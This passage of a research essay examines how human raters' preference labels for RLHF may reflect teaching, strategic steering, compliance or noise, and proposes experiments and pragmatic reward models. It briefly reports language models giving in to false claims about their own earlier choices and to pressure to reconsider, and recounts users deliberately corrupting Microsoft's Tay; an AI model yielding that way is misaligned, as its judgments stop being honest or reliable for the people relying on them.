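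A bigger obstacle is that nearly everyone agrees on what would make the game fairer. When one player offers another $1 and keeps $9, both know the split is unfair, so participants shift their answers in the same direction and the change shows up in the average. Raters who compare texts have no such shared direction. If half of them want the model to write less and the other half want it to write more, both groups may change their labels to train it without changing the average. The labels would then be less accurate reports of what raters think of each pair, but a simple comparison of group averages would not detect this.

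People may also have worse aims than fairness. Treiman and colleagues mention Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that learned from its conversations. Users deliberately taught it to be racist and antisemitic, and its account went offline within 16 hours. These users were clearly steering Tay, but they were volunteers amusing themselves, and they taught it through conversation instead of by comparing answers.

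Text also takes effort to judge, whereas anyone can see at a glance that $2 is less than $8. A rater who knows that her labels will train a model may read more carefully and notice more errors. Knowing about the training would then change her labels, but they would still be honest, and more accurate than before, so β in the standard formula would rise. Researchers who only counted changed labels would mistake this improvement for manipulation.

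The participants in the 2023 experiments didn't know how the AI would learn. It might have copied their choices, offered them as little as they would accept, or tried to be fair. Treiman and colleagues expect that people would adapt if they knew, for instance by becoming more punitive toward an AI that was trying to maximize its own earnings. Raters may be just as uncertain, which would make it hard for them to predict a label's effect. A rater who has only a general sense that she is "teaching the AI" would probably act more like the people in the 2025 study, who applied their existing standards more strictly.

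### An experiment on raters

None of these experiments involved people comparing texts. There may be no published experiment that randomly varies what people rating language-model outputs know about how their labels are used, though one would be fairly simple to run. *Opting In?* comes closest because it varied what participants could learn about training, but they still played the ultimatum game.

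The developer would give the same pairs of answers to four groups of raters and vary two pieces of information. Two groups would learn that their labels will train a model, and the other two would read an equally long notice saying that researchers will study the labels. One group under each notice would also learn that the current model tends to write long answers, while the other would read something true but irrelevant, such as the model's release date. Both notices should be true, so the developer would have to train a model on the first two groups' labels and keep the rest out of training. All four groups should see the same on-screen reminders and know that somebody will read their work, so that a feeling of being watched can't explain a difference between them.

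The answers in each pair should be of about equal quality but different length, and a separate set of raters should have split on them almost evenly. Raters are easiest to move on such pairs. The outcome would be how often each group picks the shorter answer. Here is one possible result, with invented numbers:

| Share of labels for the shorter answer | Labels go to researchers | Labels train a model |
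|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant fact about the model | 50% | 50% |
| "The model tends to write long answers" | 52% | 57% |

In this example, the remark about long answers raises the figure by 2 points even when the labels won't train anything, presumably because it makes raters notice length. When the labels do train a model, the same remark raises it by 7 points. The extra 5 points depend on raters connecting their labels with what the model will do. If raters only became more careful when they knew about the training, their choices might change in both rows, but there would be no special reason for the shorter answer to gain in the bottom row. Adding pairs in which one answer contains a plain factual error would measure care separately.

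The extra 5 points could still come from compliance. A rater who reads that the model writes long answers may take this as a hint that the developer wants shorter ones. To check, the researchers could include a question about preferred answer length in a longer questionnaire a week earlier. Raters who are steering the model should push it toward their own taste, so those who like long answers would have no reason to pick more short ones. Compliant raters would pick more short answers whatever their taste. Comparing raters' choices with their earlier preferences would also reveal shifts in opposite directions that cancel in the average.

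Separating raters who teach from raters who act strategically is harder, because both may pick the short answer to correct a wordy model. Researchers could tell some raters that most others prefer long answers. A strategic rater would then pick the short answer more often to offset the others' labels. A rater who only wanted the developer to understand her own taste would have no reason to change her labels.

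People in the ultimatum experiments kept their new standard after the training had ended, so each rater should belong to only one group. Because many people skip notices, raters in every group should answer a question about their notice before they start. The analysis should keep every rater in their original group, even those who answer incorrectly, because attentive raters may differ from inattentive ones in other ways.

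Raters may also respond by leaving. Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data*, studied contributors to Unsplash, a photography site, whose work became training data for commercial AI. They point out that creators can restrict access to their work, change what they make next, or stop making anything. Raters can likewise skip a pair or quit. If raters who dislike the idea of training a model quit after reading the notice, those who remain will look more cooperative than everyone who started, so the researchers should report how many left each group.

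An experiment of this kind could show whether telling people that their labels train an AI changes the labels a developer receives, and in which direction. It cannot identify which individual labels are misreports, because it compares groups, and a rater may label the same pair differently on different days for no reason.

### How many raters it would take

Suppose researchers want to detect a rise from 50% to 55% in the share of labels for the shorter answer. In the standard formula, that rise would move the fitted gap between the two scores from 0 to ln(55/45), or about 0.20. The researchers accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference that isn't there, and they want an 80% chance of finding one that is. If every label were independent, each group would need

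(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560 labels

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. The middle bracket measures how much single labels vary. The denominator contains the square of the difference the researchers want to detect.

But labels from the same rater aren't independent. Someone who likes short answers will pick them again and again, so her fortieth label adds less information than a first label from somebody new. The intraclass correlation measures how much of the variation in labels comes from such lasting differences between raters. At 0 it makes no difference who gave which label, and at 1 each rater always gives the same kind of label. A value of 0.05 is a plausible guess for near-even pairs, and a pilot study would have to check it. With 40 labels per rater, the number of labels has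 to grow by a factor of

1 + (40 − 1) × 0.05 = 2.95

This brings the total to about 4,600 labels, or 116 raters, in each group. The guess about the correlation matters a lot, and so does the number of labels each rater gives:

| Labels per rater | Intraclass correlation | Raters per group | Labels per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 227 | 2,270 |
| 40 | 0.01 | 55 | 2,200 |
| 40 | 0.05 | 116 | 4,640 |
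| 40 | 0.10 | 192 | 7,680 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 93 | 9,300 |

Asking each rater for more labels soon stops helping. If labels from the same rater have a correlation of 0.05, the experiment needs at least 78 raters per group (1,560 × 0.05), no matter how many pairs each rater labels. A developer with 20 raters can't make up the shortfall by having each of them label more pairs.

These numbers are enough to compare two groups, but the example above compares two differences, 7 points against 2, and each of the four groups adds random error. Detecting an extra 5 points therefore takes about twice as many raters per group, or 231, and 924 in all, who would supply about 37,000 labels. At two minutes per label and $15 an hour, wages would total roughly $18,500, which is under 4% of the $500,000 that Lambert calls a small data contract. Experts would cost much more and would be hard to find in such numbers.

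If raters are scarce, each could label 40 extra pairs before reading either notice. Adjusting for these earlier choices would remove much of the difference between raters who like short answers and raters who like long ones. If raters' tastes stay the same from one batch to the next, each group needs about 125 raters instead of 231. Each rater now labels 80 pairs, so the number of labels per group rises slightly, from 9,240 to about 10,000. The batch without a notice has to come first, because the habit that Treiman and colleagues found in 2024 could carry over into anything raters label after they hear about the training.

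The ultimatum experiments provide a rough check on whether 5 points is a sensible target. With 40 labels per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the share of short answers would vary between raters with a standard deviation of about 13.6 points. A 5-point shift is then a d of 0.37, almost the same as the 0.36 in the first ultimatum experiment. Detecting an effect on labels half as large would take four times as many raters, or about 3,700. That 2.5-point shift would change the score gap on an evenly split pair by only 0.10, and a developer might reasonably decide not to pay to detect it.

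## Ruling out unstable opinions, noise and guesswork

A rater who dislikes padding sometimes picks the longer answer anyway. She may be trying to influence the model, but she may also have misread the answers, had no opinion about them, or changed her mind. A developer needs to know how often labels change for these ordinary reasons before treating any label as an attempt to influence the model.

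### How often raters repeat their own choices

The simplest check is to show a rater the same pair twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a test in which ten people compared answers to queries from their own ChatGPT histories, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". Raters could also choose "about the same", so some mismatches may be ties rather than reversals.

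Nobody needs a hidden purpose to produce these numbers. If a literal rater picks the answer she likes better with probability p, the chance that she makes the same choice twice is

p² + (1 − p)²

With p = 0.8, this gives 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. A literal rater who picks her favorite four times out of five would repeat her choice as often as these ten people did. The calculation ignores ties and treats all pairs as equally hard, but it shows that about a third of labels can change even when no rater is trying to teach or steer the model.

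Raters can be much steadier on other tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two answers were, then scored some pairs again after a long delay, with the answers in reverse order. No score changed by more than one point on a five-point scale. But similarity may be easier to judge than preference, and on a preference scale one point can separate "slightly better" from "about the same".

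### Raters who miss a swapped answer

Psychologists have found that people often fail to notice when someone secretly replaces what they chose, an effect called choice blindness. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested for it in preference labels. Fifty Prolific workers each compared 20 pairs of short answers from Anthropic's 2022 preference dataset. After half of the choices, Wu showed the rater the selected answer alone and asked why it was better. In four of these cases per person, Wu instead showed the answer the rater had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

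Raters objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. One rater had chosen an answer that used the planet Venus to explain why Lucifer is called the "morning star". The page then displayed the other answer, which said that Lucifer *is* a planet, and the rater praised its "specific and accurate information".

The explanations were not all like that one. Wu used language models to sort them, then checked the results by hand:

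| What the rater's explanation referred to | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| The swap itself | 9.0% |
| The answer the rater had really chosen | 34.5% |
| The answer on the page | 21.0% |
| Nothing specific in either answer | 35.5% |

40% of the raters showed some awareness of the swapping. Eleven objected at least once, and another nine never objected during the task but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Studies with pictures of faces had similar results. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, 32 people in Singapore reported 16.9% of the swaps as they happened, but three quarters of them had reported a manipulation after the researchers asked whether there had been any problems. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) measured pupil dilation and found evidence that people detect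 some swaps without reporting them.

Wu concludes that people construct preferences while they answer and that pipelines shouldn't assume these preferences are stable, but the experiment supports a narrower claim. The raters chose before the swap, and a normal pipeline would have saved their choices correctly, so the 91% doesn't estimate how many labels are wrong. Wu also didn't ask anyone to judge the same pair again.

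Failing to notice a swap also doesn't prove that the first choice had no purpose. Suppose a strategic rater picks a short answer to make the model less wordy, and a moment later the page presents the long answer as her choice. She may assume she clicked the wrong button, decide it isn't worth complaining about, or not remember which text was which. Over a third of the explanations fit the original answer, so many raters apparently remembered something about why they had picked it.

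The study casts doubt on whether we can learn a rater's purpose by asking her. If a fifth of the explanations can describe an answer the rater rejected, a plausible explanation isn't good evidence of what she was thinking when she chose.

Wu also found that the raters agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, whereas Anthropic's researchers agreed with its original raters 63% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Wu takes the low figure as a hint that many labels are unstable, but the existing labels came from other people, so the disagreement could also reflect stable differences in taste. Two raters with firm but unrelated tastes would also agree on about half the pairs.

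Replacing the raters with language models would not remove the problem. Wu told fifteen models, all from 2024 or 2025, that they had chosen the answer they had in fact rejected. Nine almost always objected. But when a model's earlier reply gave its choice without reasons, four of the fifteen became much easier to fool, and DeepSeek-R1 accepted 51.7% of the false statements, up from 1.5%. When Wu described a model's choice correctly but urged it to reconsider, the typical model gave in 91.4% of the time.

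### What random labels do to a reward model

Wu tested how much unreliable labels can damage reward models by training two of them on about 160,000 of Anthropic's labeled pairs, with some of the labels reversed at random. Wu measured the reward margin, the average amount by which a model scored the chosen answer above the rejected one on separate test pairs. Reversing 16.3% of the labels halved the margin of the model with 86 million parameters, while the model with 2 billion parameters lost half its margin at 32.6%.

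Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen answer higher, changed far less. The smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were reversed and by 4.5 points when 30% were. A developer who monitors only accuracy could easily miss the damage.

The standard formula explains most of this. If a random share s of labels is wrong, an answer that would have won a share p of them now wins

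(1 − 2s)p + s

For any s below one half, an answer that would have won most of the labels still does, so the gap between the scores shrinks but the ranking stays the same. If a reward model fitted the labels perfectly, reversing 25% of them would always be enough to halve the gap, and about 15% would be enough when the gap is 3. The small model's 16.3% fits this range, but the large model's 32.6% is too high, so something the formula leaves out must have protected its margin. Wu suggests that larger models are more robust, though two models are too few to establish that.

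Guesswork mostly weakens what a reward model learns, but deliberate labels that slant the same way can change which answer it ranks higher. In the example with 100 raters who all think A is better by 0.4, 20 strategic raters who always picked B pushed the fitted gap to −0.08 and reversed the ranking. If those 20 had tossed coins instead, A would have received 58 labels and B 42, and A would still have come first, with a gap of about 0.32.

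Errors are not always spread evenly, however. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the reward signal nearly disappeared, while reversing the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. Raters waver most on close pairs, as the three-day test showed, but raters who guessed would still get about half of them right, whereas Wu reversed every label in the group. Wu's result is closer to what would happen if raters slanted all the close calls in one direction.

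### When the rater has no opinion

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, argue that developers should check whether labels express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They borrow the term *non-attitude* from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave nearly random answers when a survey repeated a policy question months later. These people had no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative.

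A *constructed preference* is a bit more substantial. The rater forms it on the spot from whatever stands out, and may form a different one later. A *genuine preference* stays the same over time and across different wordings, although Ghafouri and colleagues allow for genuine opinions that haven't settled yet. They add a separate category, the *measurement artifact*, for labels that come from confusion or careless reading.

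They recommend four checks: repeating an item, rewording it, reversing the order of the answers, and comparing a rater's judgments on different items that involve the same value. None of these would reveal that two raters understand "helpful" differently, because each can apply her own meaning consistently. Their cheapest plan repeats 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. Those repeats are enough to monitor a whole workforce but rather few for judging one person. If a rater truly agrees with herself 68% of the time, her score on 20 repeats could easily fall between 48% and 88%, and a score near the bottom of that range would look like guessing.

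Ghafouri and colleagues applied their scheme to two existing datasets. In PRISM, where people scored chatbot replies from 1 to 100, the researchers found 44 cases where the same person scored identical replies from the same model at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts, and 1 as a genuine but unsettled opinion. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another person was shown a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model and scored it 87, then 54. One could reasonably call that reply either balanced or evasive.

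The classification depends on the researchers' judgment. They called an inconsistent score a non-attitude largely because they couldn't imagine anyone having a preference about that content, so it is unsurprising that they put every inconsistent score for a greeting in that category. PRISM's raters also scored replies within conversations, so earlier messages may have affected their scores. Since the 44 cases were all selected from inconsistent scores, they can't be used to estimate what share of ordinary labels are non-attitudes.

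The other dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), contains no repeated items. In it, 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent, and in 16.7% of cases a rater's scores for the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdowns. But the average ratings for these two prompts differed by about 15 points, while the averages for the other two pairs were almost identical. The raters may have seen a real difference between the reactor prompts that the researchers didn't.

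### What a filter for inconsistent raters could discard

Ghafouri and colleagues then report that excluding the less consistent PluriHarms raters changes the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful in 18.6% of cases. Their appendix suggests a smaller effect. In simulated panels of five raters, 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%) changed when the panels came only from the more consistent half. Another 11 changed when the panels came only from the less consistent half. Together these make 28 changes, or 18.7%, so the 18.6% figure may combine the two counts.

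Some flips would be likely whatever the filter measured. Li and colleagues deliberately chose borderline prompts, and the more consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Keeping only that half raises the average by roughly 6.6 points, which is enough to push some prompts over the cutoff of 50. The simulation also doesn't compare this half with a randomly chosen half of the raters.

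The measure of inconsistency is a bigger concern. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm, and divided this by the variation in random sets of that person's scores. They treated a low ratio as a sign of stable preferences.

Suppose two people rate five prompts about self-harm, ranging from a question about which household items to keep away from someone at risk to a request for instructions. One gives scores of 90, 95, 95, 90 and 95, and the other gives 5, 20, 45, 80 and 95. If their scores vary about equally across the whole dataset, the filter favors the first rater, even though the second is better at distinguishing prevention from harm. Li and colleagues generated prompts at many different levels of harm, so careful raters should give them different scores.

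The filter could also discard permissive raters whose opinions are sincere. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, politics and other personal traits barely predicted inconsistency, so the filter may not remove one demographic group more than others. It would still make the dataset stricter. Li and colleagues built PluriHarms to preserve this kind of disagreement. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

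The filter also wouldn't reliably remove raters who try to steer the model. A strategic rater who scores every prompt about weapons at 100, to make the model refuse them all, would look very consistent on that topic. Repeating items, by contrast, would make a teaching rater look as if she had no opinion if she changed her label once the model had learned her point.

### Telling the explanations apart

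A developer can learn more by changing what raters know and seeing how their labels change. The table gives predictions for pairs of answers that are about equally good but differ in length. Cells with the same letter in a row contain roughly the same prediction, so that row's test can't distinguish between those explanations.

| Test | Literal | Teaching | Strategic | Compliant | No settled opinion |
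|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same pair comes back | Same choice, with some slips (a) | Same choice, unless her other labels have since made the point (a) | Same choice, while the model and other raters seem unchanged (a) | Same choice, while the guidelines are unchanged (a) | Close to a coin toss (b) |
| She learns that her labels train a model | No change, or fewer slips (a) | Shifts toward labels that teach her taste (b) | Shifts toward labels that push the model her way (b) | No change, unless she sees a hint in the notice (a) | No change on average (a) |
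| She learns that the current model writes long answers | Little or no change (a) | Picks short more often if she likes short answers (b) | Picks short more often if she likes short answers (b) | Picks short more often if she sees a hint, whatever her taste (c) | Picks short more often because she has nothing else to go on (c) |
| She learns that most other raters prefer long answers | No change (a) | No change (a) | Picks short more often if she likes short answers (b) | Picks long more often (c) | Picks long more often (c) |
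| She sees the employer's reference answers, which favor long ones | No change, unless they persuade her (a) | No change, unless they persuade her (a) | Matches them where she expects a check, and not elsewhere (b) | Follows them (c) | Follows them (c) |

Repeating pairs, telling raters about the training, and telling them how others label can together separate all five explanations, but no single test can. The compliant rater and the rater with no opinion are the hardest to tell apart, because both follow any cue they get. Only the repeated pairs separate them, and only where the guidelines are clear enough for a compliant rater to know what to pick. The two answers should swap sides when a pair is repeated, because otherwise a rater who always clicks the left one will seem to have firm opinions.

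Only the predictions for repeated pairs are based on data from people who compared chatbot answers. The row about training is based on the ultimatum experiments, and the row about the current model is based on data from people who trained virtual dogs. MacGlashan and colleagues note that trainers who give less feedback over time may simply be tired, but tiredness doesn't explain why they would reward a step from a bad dog and punish the same step from a good one. The last two rows are my own inferences from the definitions of the five raters.

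Since the same rater may fit different columns on different subjects, the developer should compare results by topic as well as by person.

Each test also needs a control group that judges the same pairs twice without learning anything new in between. Suppose a developer collects labels, tells the raters that the labels will train a model, and finds that 35% of their choices change on a second round. That would be weak evidence that the raters are steering, because 32% of choices in the three-day test failed to match when nobody had told the raters anything.

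## Writing a reward model that treats labels as communication

If these tests show that some raters choose labels to teach the model, the developer can still use their labels. It can infer what such a rater values from her labels if it knows how she picks them, much as people infer what a speaker means in conversation. When Alice says she ate some of the cookies, Bob concludes that she didn't eat all of them. Strictly, "some" doesn't rule out "all", but he reasons that she would have said so if she had eaten them all.

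The Rational Speech Acts framework, a model of conversation from cognitive science, expresses this reasoning mathematically. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) introduces the framework with the cookie example, then applies it to people who advise a learning algorithm in words. The framework begins with a literal listener, who takes words at their dictionary meaning. A speaker chooses her words with that listener in mind, and a pragmatic listener interprets them knowing how she chose them. With preference labels, the rater is the speaker and the reward model is the listener. Because a label has no dictionary meaning, the derivation has to start with a literal rater, whose habits give each label its ordinary meaning.

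### From the literal rater to the pragmatic learner

In the earlier question about sunlight, answer A gives the exact figure in 300 words, and answer B reads "About eight minutes." Suppose the developer considers only two hypotheses about the rater. Under hypothesis 1, the rater values only accuracy, and under hypothesis 2, she values both accuracy and brevity. The developer considers the two equally likely before seeing a label.

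A literal rater follows the standard formula. If r_H(A) is the score that A deserves under hypothesis H, she picks A with probability

P_literal(A | H) = exp(r_H(A)) / (exp(r_H(A)) + exp(r_H(B)))

Suppose A's reward is 2.2 higher than the other response's under hypothesis 1, but only 0.4 higher under hypothesis 2, where A's length counts against it. The literal rater then picks A with probability 0.9 under hypothesis 1 and 0.6 under hypothesis 2.

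The literal learner sees the label, assumes that a literal rater gave it, and applies Bayes' rule. Its belief in a hypothesis is the probability

L_literal(H | label) = P_literal(label | H) × P(H) / (the same product, summed over all hypotheses)

The equal priors cancel, so the belief in hypothesis 1 is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6 after label A and 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2 after label B.

The teaching rater knows which hypothesis is true and wants the learner to believe it. She compares how strongly the literal learner would believe the truth after each label:

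P_teach(A | H) = L_literal(H | A)^α / (L_literal(H | A)^α + L_literal(H | B)^α)

The exponent α measures how consistently the rater chooses the more informative label. At α = 1, she picks each label in proportion to the belief the learner would then have in her true values. If she values only accuracy, that belief would be 0.6 after A and 0.2 after B, so she picks A with probability 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. If she also values brevity, it would be 0.4 after A and 0.8 after B, so she picks A with probability only 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8) = 0.33, even though she thinks A is slightly better.

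Finally, the pragmatic learner applies Bayes' rule to the teaching rater instead of the literal one:

L_pragmatic(H | label) = P_teach(label | H) × P(H) / (the same product, summed over all hypotheses)

Its belief in hypothesis 1 is 0.75/(0.75 + 0.33) = 0.69 after A and 0.25/(0.25 + 0.67) = 0.27 after B.

Label B convinces the pragmatic learner less than the literal learner, whose belief in hypothesis 1 fell to 0.2, because at α = 1 the teaching rater only weakly favors the more informative label. Even a rater who cares only about accuracy picks B a quarter of the time under hypothesis 1. At α = 2 she would pick A with probability 0.9 under hypothesis 1 and 0.2 under hypothesis 2, and the pragmatic learner's belief in hypothesis 1 would be 0.82 after A and 0.11 after B. The developer therefore has to estimate α before deciding whether to trust a label more or less than a literal learner would.

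*Direct Preference Optimization for Adaptive Concept-based Explanations* (2025) uses the framework to generate explanations. Its speaker chooses in the same proportional way, but with an added term for her habits, such as favoring concise wording. For preference labels, a similar term could account for a rater's tendency to click the answer on the left.

### What a teaching rater's label measures

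Dividing the teaching rater's probability of A by her probability of B and taking logarithms gives a simpler formula:

ln(P_teach(A | H) / P_teach(B | H)) = α × (r_H(A) − r_H(B) − ln(P(A) / P(B)))

Here P(A) is the literal learner's prior probability of label A, averaged over the hypotheses. In the example it is (0.9 + 0.6)/2 = 0.75, so the last term is ln(0.75/0.25), or 1.10. For the rater who values brevity, the log-odds are 0.41 − 1.10 = −0.69, which corresponds to the probability of 0.33 above.

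The teaching rater in effect reports whether A beats B by more than the learner would expect. The people who trained virtual dogs seem to have judged each step similarly.

If a developer fits a literal reward model to many such labels, the model underestimates A's lead by 1.10 whichever hypothesis is true. If raters value only accuracy, the fitted lead is 1.10 instead of 2.20, and the model still ranks A first. If they also value brevity, the fitted lead is −0.69 instead of 0.41, and the model wrongly ranks A second.

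A literal learner can also draw the wrong conclusion about what raters value. Suppose 100 raters care only about accuracy, and each labels the pair as if hers were the first label. About 75 choose A and 25 choose B. A literal learner predicts 90 labels for A under hypothesis 1 and 60 under hypothesis 2, so by Bayes' rule the actual labels favor hypothesis 2 by about 70 to 1. It therefore concludes with near certainty that the raters want brevity, though none of them care about it. The pragmatic learner predicts 75 labels for A under hypothesis 1 and 33 under hypothesis 2, so it strongly favors hypothesis 1, which is correct.

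For a single pair, the correction adds the expected lead back. The hard part is finding out what lead the rater thought the learner expected. A rater who has watched the model write long answers for weeks may have a fair idea, but one who sees unrelated pairs from an unnamed model can only guess. The expected lead is also an average over everything a rater might value, which is easy to compute for two hypotheses but takes a lot of computation for a language model.

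The formula also makes an implausible prediction about raters who have finished teaching. Once the learner is certain that the rater values brevity, neither label can change its belief, so the formula predicts that she will choose each label with equal probability. A real rater would more likely go back to picking the answer she prefers. A usable model would therefore have to mix teaching with literal judgment, and the balance would change as the learner improved.

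### Raters who want a particular model

A strategic rater cares about what the trained model writes, and the learner's belief matters to her only as a means to that. Her formula replaces the belief with the value of the resulting policy:

P_strategic(label | H) ∝ exp(α × V_H(label))

V_H(label) = the sum, over all answers y, of π(y | label) × r_H(y)

∝ means "is proportional to", and π(y | label) is how often the policy will write answer y after training on that label. To choose a label well, a strategic rater would have to predict how it changes the reward model and how far training then moves the policy.

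Her choice can differ from the teaching rater's even when both have the same values. Suppose a rater values accuracy and brevity, and after training the model writes each answer as often as the literal learner expects her to pick it. On prompts like the sunlight question, the model would write the short answer 22% of the time after label A and 34% after label B. She prefers the long answer there by 0.4, so she loses about 0.05 from the extra 12 percentage points. On other prompts, the longer answer adds only padding, so the two answers are equally accurate and she prefers the short one by 1. The model would write it 59% of the time after A and 68% after B, so she gains about 0.09 from label B. Her best label would be A if every prompt resembled the sunlight question, but B if more than about 35% of prompts were of the padded kind. The teaching rater leans toward B in both cases.

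Sumers and colleagues call the number of future situations a speaker has in mind her *horizon*. In their formula, a statement's usefulness is a weighted average of its effect on the present choice and its expected effect on later ones. The longer the horizon, the more weight the later choices get.

A speaker with a short horizon has good reason to lie. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021), in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, simulated a game in which a listener picks one of three objects. Each object's value is the sum of the values of its color and its shape, and the speaker may state the value of one color or shape, truthfully or not. The researchers averaged over all 84 possible sets of three objects:

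| What the speaker tries to influence | True statements | Listener picks the best object | Average reward in this set | Average reward over all sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The listener's beliefs | 100% | 50% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| The choice of the best object | 33% | 77% | 1.18 | 0.49 |
| The value of whatever the listener picks | 36% | 74% | 1.28 | 0.52 |

Speakers who wanted to influence the listener's choice might claim that circles were worth 2 when they were worth 1. The exaggeration improved choices among the objects available at the time but made other choices slightly worse. Similarly, a rater who exaggerates to correct the model on the pairs she has in mind may make it worse on prompts she hasn't considered.

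People seem more reluctant to exaggerate than these simulated speakers. In the 2022 study, 99 Prolific participants acted as mushroom guides and chose 2,772 pieces of advice from menus to give to tourists. They regularly picked a true statement even when an exaggerated one would have led the tourist to better mushrooms. But the guides wanted the same thing as the tourists, and a rater trying to outweigh other raters has more to gain from exaggeration.

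### Discounting a known agenda

To read a strategic rater's labels, the learner again works backward, this time from the strategic formula. That is easiest when it knows what she is after. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, model a speaker who wants the listener to believe a particular claim but also feels some pull toward the truth. Suppose a rater wants the developer to believe hypothesis 2, whether or not she values brevity herself. With α = 1, their speaker becomes

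P_agenda(label | H) ∝ L_literal(H | label) × L_literal(2 | label)^k

where k is the strength of the agenda. At k = 0 she is an ordinary teaching rater. At k = 1 she picks A with probability 0.6 if hypothesis 1 is true and 0.2 if hypothesis 2 is true.

A learner that models the rater's agenda gives less weight to label B, because she would often give it anyway. After B, the learner assigns hypothesis 1 a probability of 0.33 at k = 1 and 0.44 at k = 3. This probability approaches 0.5 as k grows, and at 0.5 the label carries no information. Label A becomes stronger evidence as k grows, because she gives it against her own interest. After A, the probability of hypothesis 1 is 0.75 at k = 1 and 0.82 at k = 3.

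Human listeners discount evidence in much the same way if they expect the speaker to have an agenda. In an experiment by Barnett and colleagues, 723 people judged whether five hidden sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, averaged more or less than 5 inches. A contestant who could see all the sticks would earn a reward if the judge believed that they were long (or, in other rounds, short), and could show one stick as evidence. A 6-inch stick is in itself weak evidence for a long average, but a contestant's choice to show it suggests that they had no longer stick to show. Two thirds of the participants expected contestants to show their strongest evidence, and weak evidence moved them away from the contestant's claim, to 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral. The other participants, who did not expect this, stayed at 50.1.

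The contestants' incentives in that game were public knowledge, but a developer rarely knows a rater's agenda. A rater who sincerely prefers short answers may produce the same labels as one who is strategically trying to make the model favor them.

### Raters who follow the guidelines

For a compliant rater, the formula needs a second set of scores. Let g(A) be how well A does by the guidelines, or by the employer's taste as she understands it. She then labels as if each answer's score were

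x × r_H(answer) + (1 − x) × g(answer)

She is a literal rater at x = 1, while at x = 0 her own values don't affect her labels, and the developer can learn only about its own guidelines from them. Coyne describes a reward model's score as reflecting how closely an output follows the criteria that raters were given, which fits a workforce with x near 0.

This kind of mixture comes from work on politeness. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) describes a speaker whose friend has a new haircut. She weighs telling the truth against making him feel good, and a pragmatic listener infers from her words both what she thinks of the haircut and how much she cares about tact. A reward model could likewise estimate both x and the rater's values.

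The table shows how different raters would label the sunlight pair. In this example, the guidelines put accuracy first, so a fully compliant rater picks A 90% of the time, whatever her own values. The last two columns show the probability that a learner assigns to hypothesis 1 when it knows the kind of rater.

| Rater | Picks A under 1 | Picks A under 2 | Belief in 1 after A | Belief in 1 after B |
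|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Teaching (α = 1) | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| Campaigning for brevity (k = 1) | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Half compliant (x = 0.5) | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Fully compliant (x = 0) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A developer who doesn't know which row applies can average over the rows. For instance, if a rater is equally likely to be literal or teaching, she picks A with probability 0.83 under hypothesis 1 and 0.47 under hypothesis 2. The belief in hypothesis 1 then becomes 0.64 if she picks A and 0.25 if she picks B.

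Sumers and colleagues tested this kind of averaging on the mushroom guides' advice by measuring the average reward a learner would earn in later mushroom patches. A literal learner earned 0.79. Two learners that assumed a fixed horizon for every guide earned 0.83 and 0.91, and one that inferred the horizon from each piece of advice earned 0.94. A learner that knew the horizon from the experiment's design earned slightly less, 0.93, evidently because the guides didn't always plan as far ahead as their instructions implied.

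### Reading what raters choose to mention

A preference label alone gives a pragmatic learner little information, because the rater has only two options. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), raters choose the better of two items and also say which features mattered to the choice. The system then treats any feature they left out as irrelevant.

This assumption lets the system turn one label into several. Suppose each mushroom has two features, with values (0, 1) for the first mushroom and (10, 2) for the second. A person prefers the first mushroom and mentions only the first feature, perhaps because it measures poison. The system swaps the values of the unmentioned feature, creating the mushrooms (0, 2) and (10, 1), and records that the person would prefer (0, 2) to (10, 1). If there are six features and she mentions one, one answer can produce up to 31 extra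 pairs, one for each combination of swaps.

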